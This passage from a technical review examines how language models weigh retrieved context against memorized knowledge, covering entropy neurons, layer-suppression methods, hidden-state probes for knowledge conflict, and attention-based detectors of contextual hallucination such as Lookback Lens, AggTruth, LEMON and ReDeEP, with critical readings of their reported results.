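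That second requirement depends on the order the examples happen to be in. When Kim and Park replaced it with measures of variation that ignore order, the results on three datasets were about the same as with the original score alone, which makes their explanation less convincing. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) instead trains similar neurons to help the model handle irrelevant documents.

### Entropy neurons and copying

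Some neurons in the last layer affect the answer without favouring any particular word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work. They write into directions of the residual stream that have almost no direct effect on the final comparison with the vocabulary. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so the rescaling step before the comparison divides by a larger number and shrinks all the logits together.

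Suppose London has a logit of 6 and Warsaw has a logit of 3, so London is about 20 times as probable ($e^3$). If an entropy neuron halves both logits, London is about 4.5 times as probable ($e^{1.5}$) and still ranks first. The distribution becomes flatter (its entropy rises), but the ranking hardly changes. Direct logit attribution does not capture this effect because it holds the rescaling fixed.

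Stolfo and colleagues connected these neurons to copying by giving GPT-2 small a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, they capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first pass, and the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. Disabling an induction head made the same neuron less active. They conclude that the neuron lowers the model's confidence during copying, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake.

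Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons also affect which source wins. Their prompts repeat a false statement, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In five models they set the entropy neurons, at most 2 in every 1,000 of the last layer's neurons, to their average activation. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of equal size. The table shows how many memory answers and "neither" answers became context answers, in per cent, with the average for random sets in brackets:

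| Model | Memory to context | Neither to context | All answers that changed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.1 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 (0.2) | 2.5 (0.3) | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.3) | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 (0.9) | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The direction of the changes supports this, but the effect is tiny. Only Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B switched more answers from memory to the context than in the control. In the other three models, the extra copying replaced answers that had matched neither source.

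The effect is small because the models always output the highest-scoring token, and shrinking every logit by the same factor can't change which token that is. Any switch has to come from the neurons' weaker, uneven effects on individual tokens. The result also depends on the value that replaces the neurons' activations. In Llama-3-8B, setting the activations far above their average changed the source of 99.5 per cent of answers, probably more because it disrupted the model than because of the neurons' normal role.

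### Questions without a passage

The three interventions differ greatly in scale. In Llama-3-8B, ParamMute switches off eight layers with about 115,000 neurons, IRCAN strengthens at most 16 of 458,752 neurons, and the entropy experiment changes about ten. Only ParamMute is designed to reduce the model's reliance on memorized facts, so its effect on questions without a passage matters most.

Huang and colleagues measured it by training the model with full suppression and then varying $\lambda$ at test time. Besides the maths problems of GSM8K, they used GPQA (difficult science questions) and CoQA (conversational questions). The scores are:

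| Version | GSM8K | GPQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.1 | 29.2 | 50.9 |
| ParamMute, $\lambda = 0$ | 9.9 | 27.9 | 45.6 |
| ParamMute, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 54.4 | 28.8 | 52.3 |
| ParamMute, $\lambda = 1$ | 63.7 | 30.6 | 57.5 |

The paper takes the drop at $\lambda = 0$ as evidence that the method suppresses parametric knowledge. But the largest loss by far is on GSM8K, where the numbers are in the question and the model mainly has to calculate, so the suppressed layers evidently do more than recall facts. Scores on GPQA, which depends more on stored knowledge, barely changed, although they were already close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

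Restoring the layers restores the scores, so a RAG system could suppress the layers only when it has documents to read. While they were suppressed, it would still lose much of its ability to calculate with the figures in those documents.

IRCAN leaves memory in place, but it also lowered some benchmark scores. Llama-3-8B fell from 50.7 to 36.9 per cent on GSM8K, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 65.8 to 57.8 on MMLU's exam questions, though most other scores moved by less than three points. Kim and Park's tests include questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer, so a correct answer probably came from memory. With IRCAN, accuracy on these questions fell from 4.4 to 4.1 per cent on Natural Questions and rose from 15.2 to 18.0 on HotpotQA, so strengthening context neurons did not consistently weaken recall. Tighidet and colleagues tested only conflict prompts, so the effect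 of removing entropy neurons on ordinary recall is unknown.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, a paper that shares several authors with *ParamMute*, object to suppressing a fixed set of layers whatever the model is generating. SPARK gives every feed-forward layer its own scale, recalculated at each token from the residual stream:

$$\alpha_t^l = \lambda_\alpha\, \sigma(w_l \cdot h_t^l + b_l)$$

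Here $h_t^l$ is the layer's input, $\sigma$ maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_\alpha$ sets the maximum scale. Reinforcement learning compares complete answers with reference answers and adjusts only $w_l$ and $b_l$, which amount to less than 0.01 per cent of the model's parameter count. Every scale starts at 1, so the model initially behaves as before. A scale can also rise above 1, which strengthens memory when the retrieved evidence is weak. The reported gain over competing methods is at most 3.49 per cent on standard RAG tasks.

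## Probes for conflict between context and memory in the hidden states

Most interventions on heads and feed-forward layers work the same way whether or not the context contradicts the model's memory. If the network contained a readable signal of this conflict, a system could intervene or warn the user only when the conflict occurs. Researchers look for such a signal by training probes on hidden states (the residual stream after a given layer).

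### Training a probe before the answer starts

The usual place to probe is the last position of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole prompt but has produced none of the answer. The researcher records the hidden state $x$ at one layer for many prompts, labels each prompt 1 if it contains a conflict and 0 if it doesn't, and fits a logistic regression:

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

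The probe is linear because it uses only a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. Fitting a separate probe for each layer shows where in the network the conflict becomes detectable. The test questions have to differ from the training questions, or the probe could score well by memorizing the training questions.

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a random conflict prompt a higher score than a random prompt without a conflict, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three conflict prompts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three prompts without a conflict scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The conflict prompt has the higher score in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.78.

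A warning system also needs a threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 for probes on individual tokens while models reasoned at length about images and text. But in the paper's error analysis, the probe missed 46.6 per cent of the conflict tokens.

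A probe can score well by detecting the prompt's length, topic or wording, which the hidden state also encodes, rather than the conflict between context and memory. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe learns these nearly as well as the real labels, it is flexible enough to memorize arbitrary labels, and its accuracy on the real task is little evidence that the hidden state encodes the conflict.

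A probe can score well by detecting surface features of the text that correlate with the real labels, and a control with random labels won't reveal this. To check for it, researchers can train a classifier on the text alone and see whether a probe on the hidden states does better, as *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) does for a different signal. A more direct control for context-memory conflict would test the probe on altered passages about facts the model never memorized. These passages also contain out-of-place names but contradict nothing in memory. If the probe flags them as often as real conflicts, it is detecting the alteration rather than the conflict.

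### Reading the conflict and predicting the source

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, asked whether a probe can detect a conflict between context and memory, and whether it can predict which source the model will use. The study was preliminary to the group's work on steering with sparse-autoencoder features, and both compared passages that agree with a model's memorized answer with passages that contradict it.

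Probes for the conflict in Llama-3-8B performed at chance in the early layers on NQ-Swap. Their accuracy began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90 per cent at layer 13 or 14 of 32, and then declined slightly. Probes in Llama-2-7B followed the same trend on NQ-Swap, MacNoise and ConflictQA, a synthetic dataset with passages for and against a model's memorized answers. After layer 14, probes on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers did clearly worse than probes on the hidden state. This suggests later layers add little new information about the conflict.

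The researchers kept the test questions separate and averaged 20 training runs, but they report no control task and no classifier trained on the text alone. Chance performance in the early layers can't replace these controls, because all the prompts follow the same format and the early hidden state at the last position contains almost nothing about the passage. The rise in performance from layer 8 shows that information about the passage has reached this position. That information could be about a contradiction with memory, or only about a name that doesn't fit the rest of the passage.

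Zhao and colleagues used only conflict prompts to train probes that predict whether the model answered from context or from memory. The probes improved up to layer 16 or 17. This comparison is better controlled because every passage contradicts memory, so a probe can't predict the source from the type of passage. However, the questions still differ between the two groups. Yu and colleagues found that models rely more on memory for countries that are common in the training data, so a probe could partly be predicting the source from how well known the subject is. The hidden state may also favour one of the two answers by layer 16 or 17, in which case the probe would be detecting an answer that has already begun to form.

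The researchers conclude that the model selects a source after it detects the conflict, because the signal for selection peaks two or three layers later than the signal for conflict. The gap between the peaks is weak evidence for that order. The two sets of probes learned different tasks from different groups of prompts, and a peak shows where information is easiest to read, which may not be where the model uses it.

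They also found that the source affects the shape of the hidden state. They call the property skewness, meaning the degree to which a few large entries dominate the vector. They measured it with kurtosis, which gives extreme entries a very large weight, the Gini index, familiar from studies of income inequality, and the Hoyer measure. For a vector with $d$ entries, the Hoyer measure is

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

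where $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the vector's ordinary length. The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a length of 2, but the first has a Hoyer value of 0 and the second a value of 1.

When Llama-3-8B answered from context, its hidden states were more skewed from layer 20 to layer 30 than when it answered from memory. In Llama-2-7B the difference began at layer 17. Neither $\lVert x \rVert_1$ nor $\lVert x \rVert_2$ differed significantly between the two groups. The Hoyer measure of skew depends only on the ratio of these norms, so the difference must be too small to be significant in either norm alone. In Llama-3-8B, the difference in skew appears a few layers after the answer's source (context or memory) is most predictable, so it is more likely a consequence of the choice than a cause.

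### Marking conflicting statements in retrieved documents

A probe on the whole prompt doesn't show which statement in a document causes the conflict. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes ProbeRAG, which probes one statement at a time. The researchers first gave models pairs of statements, one that agreed with the model's memory and one that contradicted it, and plotted the hidden states in two dimensions. The two kinds of statement formed separate clusters, which became less distinct when the researchers added irrelevant text.

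The experiments don't establish the paper's claim that the clusters are linearly separable. The plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances to keep neighbouring points together, so a gap in the plot may not correspond to a flat boundary in the original space. The ProbeRAG probe is a small three-layer network, which can learn curved boundaries.

The researchers trained the probe on 1,000 examples from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge that gives each fact in an original and an edited form. They then tested it on RAG datasets, including a version of the reading test SQuAD with altered facts. The table shows its accuracy in per cent:

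| Model | MQuAKE | FaithEval | ConFiQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97.3 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 82.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 96.5 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 79.6 |
| Mistral 0.3 | 98.4 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 82.6 |

The probe loses 10 to 17 points on new material but stays well above chance. It may still be too inaccurate for documents in which conflicts are rare. Suppose one statement in ten conflicts with memory and the probe misclassifies 12.5 per cent of each kind. Out of 100 statements, it would flag about 9 correctly and about 11 wrongly, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

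The probe may also be separating true statements from false ones instead of detecting conflict with the model's memory, since the original facts are typically true and the edited ones false. Testing it on facts the model has memorized wrongly would distinguish the two explanations, because the true version of such a fact conflicts with the model's memory.

In the full method, GPT-4o splits the retrieved text into single-fact sentences, and a small embedding model keeps the ten most similar to the question. The probe classifies each sentence, and the system tags those that conflict with the model's memory. The researchers then fine-tune the model to answer correctly and to attend more strongly to the tagged text. The model therefore relies more on these sentences, including any false ones someone has planted.

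On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave exactly the context answer 49.0 per cent of the time unmodified and 91.7 per cent with ProbeRAG. Most of this gain came from fine-tuning on 13,500 other ConFiQA examples, since the score was still 86.4 per cent when the researchers removed the probe and its tags. The probe mattered more on FaithEval, where the unmodified model scored 53.1 per cent, the version without the probe 47.6 per cent, and the full method 64.4 per cent.

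The researchers also varied the quality of the probe. Random tags gave an F1 score (word overlap) of 60.3, slightly below the 61.7 without a probe, while the standard probe gave 74.4. Accurate tags therefore help the fine-tuned model. An outside fact-checker might supply equally useful tags, so the gain doesn't show that the original model was using the signal in its hidden states.

### Conflicts between documents

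Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found similar signals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, but they studied documents that disagree with each other, so their results are only indirect evidence about conflicts with memory. Their 5,781 examples cover six types of conflict: false claims, incompatible chains of reasoning, facts that change over time, answers at different levels of detail, opposing opinions, and different people with the same name.

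A linear probe was trained at each layer to distinguish a conflicting set of documents from a consistent one. For most types of conflict, the AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle or late layers. The probes detected conflicts involving time or shared names at earlier layers than those involving false claims or incompatible reasoning.

The researchers made the consistent sets by removing documents or statements from the conflicting ones, so the probe could have used prompt length as a cue. But length can't fully explain the results, because the AUROC stayed near chance when news articles about the same event conflicted only through emphasis and choice of facts, even though the consistent sets were again shorter. The probes worked best when the texts contradicted each other openly.

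The geometry of the hidden states also varied by type of conflict. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the variation among examples lay in the ten main directions. Temporal conflicts concentrated the variation in these directions, while shared names and different levels of detail spread it over more directions. False claims and incompatible reasoning made little difference. Removing documents also changes how varied the prompts are, which could produce some of these effects.

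The order of the documents had a clearer effect. For each example, the researchers compared the hidden state for all the documents combined with the state for each document alone. At every layer, the combined state was closer in direction to the state for the first document than to the others. The answers showed the same bias. Questions about people with the same name had about three documents on average, and the first document accounted for 69 per cent of the total contribution to Llama's response. It still accounted for 59 per cent after the researchers shuffled the documents, so the bias is towards the first position rather than a particular text.

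### How context changes the direction for truth

Other researchers have found directions in the residual stream that separate true statements from false ones. A passage claiming that London is the capital of Poland could move the statement "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" towards the false side of such a direction. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested for this kind of shift and found that truth probes generally respond to preceding sentences that support or contradict a statement, but often also to sentences that should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues also moved a premise along the truth direction to see whether the conclusion's position changed, and their results suggest that the model uses such directions when it draws inferences from the context.

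*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on isolated factual statements also worked for answers drawn from a passage. This test measures whether answers are faithful to the passage, so a high score from a truth probe doesn't guarantee that the passage is true.

The context could also change the direction itself. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, gave four models a statement and told them either to support or to refute it, with and without a relevant passage. They recorded the hidden state just before the first token of the response. For each statement, the "truth vector" $v$ is the state before a true response minus the state before a false one. They measured how far the passage rotates this vector and how much it stretches it:

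$$\theta = \arccos \frac{v_{\text{context}} \cdot v_{\text{none}}}{\lVert v_{\text{context}} \rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{none}} \rVert}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert v_{\text{context}} \rVert}{\lVert v_{\text{none}} \rVert}$$

If the vector is (1, 0) without a passage and (1, 1) with one, it has rotated by 45 degrees and become about 1.4 times as long.

In early layers, the two vectors were almost at right angles. The angle was smallest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, and in later layers it either stayed stable or grew again. Passages that contradicted memory produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. Contradicting passages also rotated Llama's vector 13 to 22 degrees more in the final layer than random text did, while agreeing passages often rotated it less than random text did.

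Adarsh and colleagues conclude that contradictory context causes larger geometric changes overall, but their figures for length in the final layer mostly point the other way:

| Model | Passage agrees with memory | Passage contradicts memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.16 | 1.26 |

Only SmolLM's vector lengthened more when the passage contradicted memory. The paper's formula squares both lengths, but its text describes the unsquared ratio, so a value of 1.20 may mean that the vector grew by 20 per cent or by about 10 per cent.

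These measurements may also have less to do with truth than the name suggests. The true response supports a true statement and refutes a false one, so relabelling a statement reverses both of its vectors without changing their lengths or the angle between them. The results would therefore be the same if every true-or-false label in the data were wrong. The experiment measures how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. Neither the rotation nor the stretching was consistently related to changes in the probabilities the models gave to "True" and "False".

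### What registering a conflict means

Zhao and colleagues say that models "internally register" a conflict, but a readable signal doesn't necessarily affect the answer. In their recall experiment, for example, Wei and colleagues deleted the direction that identified the country and found that the country was readable many layers before the answer depended on it. A similar test for conflicts would delete the probe's direction around layer 14 and check whether this changes the shares of context and memory answers more than deleting a random direction does. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports such a test.

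A model can also answer incorrectly even when a probe can detect the conflict in its hidden states. In the study by Yang and colleagues, temporal conflicts were among the first to become readable in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, yet the model answered only 19.5 per cent of the questions involving them correctly. GPT-OSS-20B showed similar signals and answered 63.2 per cent correctly. A model can detect that two documents disagree without being able to identify which one applies to the year in the question.

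The ProbeRAG results suggest the same for conflicts with memory. The probe for Llama 3.1 classified 87.5 per cent of ConFiQA statements correctly, but the unmodified model gave the exact answer from the context for only 22.5 to 49.0 per cent of questions, depending on the question set. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the probe classifies single statements, while the model has to find the right statement in a longer text, sometimes as part of a chain of facts.

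A model that answers Warsaw despite a passage about London may have detected the conflict and still answered from memory, or it may have failed to process the passage's claim. Zhao and colleagues could tell these cases apart by testing their conflict probe separately on the prompts that the model answered from memory, but they report only its overall performance. If the probe detects the conflict on those prompts too, the information reached the last position but did not change the answer. Increasing attention to the passage might then do little, because the failure would lie in how later layers choose between the two answers.

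## Detecting answers that depart from the context

Researchers train conflict probes on passages chosen or altered to contradict a known fact, but a RAG system in use usually receives true passages. It writes several sentences about them, and its answer may follow the passages except in a single phrase. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat added "$100m (£64m)" to a summary of a news article, although that sum does not appear in the article. Such a phrase may come from memory, or the model may have made it up, so there may be no memorized fact to compare it with.

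Researchers call these errors contextual hallucinations. To train a detector, they need responses with the unsupported words marked. Human annotators did this for RAGTruth, a dataset of answers, news summaries and texts based on structured data. Several later studies instead had GPT-4o mark the errors by comparing each response with the passage, without access to the model's activations. No test against those labels can show that a detector is more accurate than GPT-4o, because every disagreement counts as the detector's error. The main advantage of using activations is that it takes less computation, since a system could flag an error while the model is still writing, without running a second large model.

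### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector from attention weights alone. For each head, they compare the average attention on the $N$ tokens of the prompt with the average attention on the $t-1$ tokens the model has written so far:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{prompt}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1} \alpha_j$$

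Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens, the model has written 10, and an attention head gives 60 per cent of its attention to the prompt. The average prompt token receives 0.6/200 = 0.003 and the average new token 0.4/10 = 0.04, so the lookback ratio is 0.003/(0.003 + 0.04), or about 0.07. The ratio is low even though most of the attention is on the prompt, because it compares the average attention per token. A head that attended equally to every token would have a ratio of 0.5.

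Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 attention heads, so each new token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged these over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression, the Lookback Lens, to predict whether the prompt supports that text. They used the model's summaries of 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DM dataset and its answers to 2,655 Natural Questions items. GPT-4o found errors in about half of the summaries and a third of the answers. In a check of 70 summaries, its judgments matched human annotators' 97 per cent of the time.

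More attention to the prompt is a sign of a supported answer for some attention heads, while for others the better sign is more attention to the newly written text. Chuang and colleagues suggest that this second kind of head keeps the answer consistent with itself. In one test, using only the 100 heads whose attention to the prompt most strongly predicted a supported answer lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.754, while using the 100 most influential heads of both kinds lowered it only to 0.828.

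### Performance on another task

The researchers tested the detectors in two ways. In the easier test, they supplied the boundaries of the supported and unsupported phrases. In the other, the detector scored every window of eight tokens, as it would have to in a running system. The table gives the AUROC of detectors trained on one task and tested on the other:

| Detector | Known phrases, questions to summaries | Known phrases, summaries to questions | Windows, questions to summaries | Windows, summaries to questions |
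|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Hidden-state probe, layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Text-only checker | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

On eight-token windows, even the Lookback Lens ranked about a third of pairs in the wrong order. The hidden-state probe had scored at least 0.95 on windows from its own training task, so it had mostly learned patterns specific to that task. The text-only checker, a model trained on about 731,000 examples to judge whether one text follows from another, may be at a disadvantage here because eight tokens often don't contain a complete claim.

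Chuang and colleagues also used the Lookback Lens to guide generation. The model writes eight candidates for the next eight tokens, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. On XSum, another set of news articles, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0 to 58.6 per cent. The paper calls this a 9.6 per cent reduction in hallucination, but that figure is in percentage points, and the number of faulty summaries fell by 18.8 per cent, from 510 to 414. Choosing candidates with the hidden-state probe gave no improvement, so the extra sampling doesn't explain the gain. The text-only checker did just as well as the Lookback Lens, with 59.0 per cent of summaries correct.

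The Lookback Lens counts attention to the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question, so rewording either may change its ratios. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) uses only the attention on the passage. It tests four measures for each head: the total attention on the passage, how widely that attention is spread (its entropy), how similar it is to that of other heads in the layer, and how far it is from the layer's average.

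They also retrained the Lookback Lens on responses to their own prompts. The table shows the AUROC on eight-token windows for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first two columns are for detectors trained on Natural Questions, and the last two are for detectors trained on CNN/DM summaries.

| Detector | XSum | CNN/DM | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.643 | 0.681 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
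| Hidden-state probe, layer 24 | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| AggTruth (total attention), selected heads | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.660 |
| AggTruth (total attention), all heads | 0.582 | 0.697 | 0.722 | 0.660 |

After training on summaries, the Lookback Lens was barely better than chance on questions, although Chuang and colleagues had reported a score of 0.660 for the same kind of transfer. How well it generalizes therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up, such as the wording of the prompt. AggTruth did much better on questions. AggTruth's lead on XSum is less certain, because Matys and colleagues used test scores to choose the method for selecting heads, and without selection AggTruth scored below the Lookback Lens.

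The paper also quotes scores of 0.530 and 0.649 for a state-of-the-art text-only checker. These match the scores of a smaller checker that Chuang and colleagues trained themselves, while the larger one scored 0.571 and 0.618. AggTruth's scores are higher than all four, but the comparison is approximate because the detectors were tested on different responses.

The best measure of attention varied between models, and attention did not always beat hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a hidden-state probe trained on summaries scored 0.860 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.766 for AggTruth. In Gemma-2-9B, a similar probe scored 0.316, worse than random guessing.

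How well a detection signal works also depends on the type of error. In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the share of attention that heads give to earlier tokens. This share was lower in unfaithful CNN/DM summaries than in faithful ones, but it did not separate true from false answers in HaluEval, which they used to study factual errors. Low attention to a passage may indicate that the model has neglected it, but this is weak evidence of whether the answer is true.

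### Moving a detector to an unseen model

A detector is harder to maintain if it needs new labels for every model. Chuang and colleagues applied their classifier for Llama-2-7B-Chat to the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 1,600 heads. They ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression to estimate the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. When they also changed the task, the AUROC on known phrases was 0.735 and 0.782, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for a classifier trained on the larger model. In guided decoding, the transferred classifier raised the share of correct XSum summaries by 3.2 percentage points, about half the gain from the text-only checker.

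Attention heads are harder to match between models from different families. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and heads, but *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between the two models' lookback ratios at the same layer and head positions for the same unsupported token.

LEMON is a detector that represents the text as a graph. Each token is a node, and the links carry the attention between tokens, with one value for every attention head. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so LEMON processes the graph with a neural network whose output doesn't change when those heads are reordered. The detector also uses the probability that the language model gave to each token it wrote.

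Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on the responses of five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this so that each model was the unseen one once. The table shows the average AUROC over the three RAGTruth tasks and six models:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.694 |
| LEMON, attention only | 0.656 |
| LEMON, token probabilities only | 0.645 |
| Token probability without training | 0.598 |
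| Lookback Lens, after matching heads across models | 0.571 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.514 |

Attention improved on token probabilities by about five points, so it carries some information that transfers between models. The benefit was uneven, and on Mistral-7B LEMON scored 0.685, compared with 0.676 for the untrained probability score. RAGTruth has labels for only some of the six models, so Qwen2.5-32B labelled the responses of the others. Two of the tested models are also Qwen models, which may have affected their labels.

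Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not compare LEMON with a text-only checker, which they consider too slow to run during generation. LEMON added 6 to 8 per cent to the time Llama-2-13B took to generate a token. Most of the added time went to extracting the attention weights and updating the graph. Matys and colleagues note that flash attention, a common way to speed up models, doesn't make these weights available.

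### Attention to a passage is not use of it

These detectors assume that a model attends differently when it departs from the passage, but a model can attend to the relevant text and still write something else. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, took hallucinated responses by Llama-2-7B-Chat from RAGTruth and found the part of the document that received the most attention while the model wrote the unsupported words. In 77.5 per cent of cases, GPT-4o judged that this part revealed the conflict with the response. Basu and colleagues had found the same for a single attention head, which attended to the answer in the passage even when the model answered from memory.

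Sun and colleagues suggest that the loss may be due to copy suppression, in which some attention heads lower the score of a token that other heads have copied. They did not test this.

A model can also copy the wrong token from the right passage. If a sentence in an article gives a company's revenue and profit, the model may attend to that sentence but report the profit as revenue. The lookback ratio would still be high because the model is using the passage. The model also computes its attention weights before it selects the next token, so the weights at that step are the same whether it writes the right number or the wrong one. Matys and colleagues therefore describe each token by the attention at the following step, the first step that the token can influence.

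When memory and context agree, an attention-based detector might flag an answer that the passage supports. For example, a model may answer from memory that Warsaw is the capital of Poland while giving little attention to a passage that says the same. If the detector accepts the answer, that doesn't show that the model would have followed a passage that named another city.

### Scoring the passage and memory separately

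ReDeEP tries to account for information that the model attends to but doesn't use. For each head, it takes the 10 per cent of context tokens that receive the most attention and averages their final-layer hidden states, giving a vector $e$. The external context score is the cosine similarity between this vector and the final hidden state $x_n$ at the current position:

$$E_n = \frac{e \cdot x_n}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x_n \rVert}$$

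A head that attends to the relevant sentence still gets a low score if the model's output has little to do with that sentence. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher average scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. This doesn't identify which heads are responsible, because every head's score at a given position uses the same $x_n$, and nearly all the scores will rise together if the output resembles the passage as a whole. ReDeEP uses heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to, because their scores were more strongly related to hallucination.

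The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction. Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens before and after the layer to get two probability distributions, $p$ and $q$, and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between them:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

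With a base-2 logarithm, the JSD is in bits and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose London has a probability of 0.6 and Warsaw 0.4 before the layer, and London has 0.3 and Warsaw 0.7 after it. The JSD is then about 0.07 bits, and it would be the same if the layer had made the reverse change. The score therefore measures the size of the change but not its direction, so it would count a layer that supports the context answer as adding parametric knowledge.

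In hallucinated responses, the scores were higher in the later feed-forward layers. ReDeEP sums the scores of the layers most strongly related to hallucination (the set $F$) and subtracts those of the copying heads (the set $A$):

$$H_n = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_n^{l} - \beta \sum_{h \in A} E_n^{h}$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, so a token gets a high hallucination score when the feed-forward layers change the prediction a lot and the output has little in common with the attended text. The score for a response is the average over its tokens. A second version divides the passage and the response into chunks and compares the text of the most strongly connected chunks directly, using a separate embedding model to measure their similarity.

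The table gives the AUROC on RAGTruth. RAGAS is a text-only checker, and SEP is a probe on hidden states.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, tokens | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.752 |
| ReDeEP, chunks | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.729 |
| RAGAS | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.678 |
| SEP | 0.714 | 0.809 | 0.700 |

ReDeEP beat the alternatives for all three models, though by less than two points for the Llama 2 models. On Dolly, a second dataset with accurate passages, the chunk version again did best, scoring 0.735 to 0.842. The token version did worse than TruLens, another text-only checker, for two of the three models. Some of ReDeEP's advantage on Dolly may therefore come from the embedding model rather than the activations.

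To test for a causal role, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes lowered the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to nearby heads or layers did. This shows that the selected components matter for truthful text, but it is weaker evidence that they cause hallucinations in normal use, because a tenfold increase is a severe disruption and the probability could have fallen for other reasons.

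Another experiment raises doubts about the parametric score. Sun and colleagues selected questions that the model could answer correctly without the documents. The feed-forward layers scored lower on these questions than in hallucinated responses, and the researchers conclude that the model relied more on the passage. But when passage and memory agree, the feed-forward layers may have little left to change, so their score could be low even if memory contributed to the answer.

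Sun and colleagues use the score to correct answers with a method called AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN). When a token's hallucination score exceeds a threshold, AARF amplifies the copying heads and weakens the selected feed-forward layers. It intervenes only on tokens above the threshold, whereas ParamMute suppresses a fixed set of layers throughout an answer. GPT-4o rated the corrected answers above the originals overall, but the researchers describe the reduction in hallucinations as limited.

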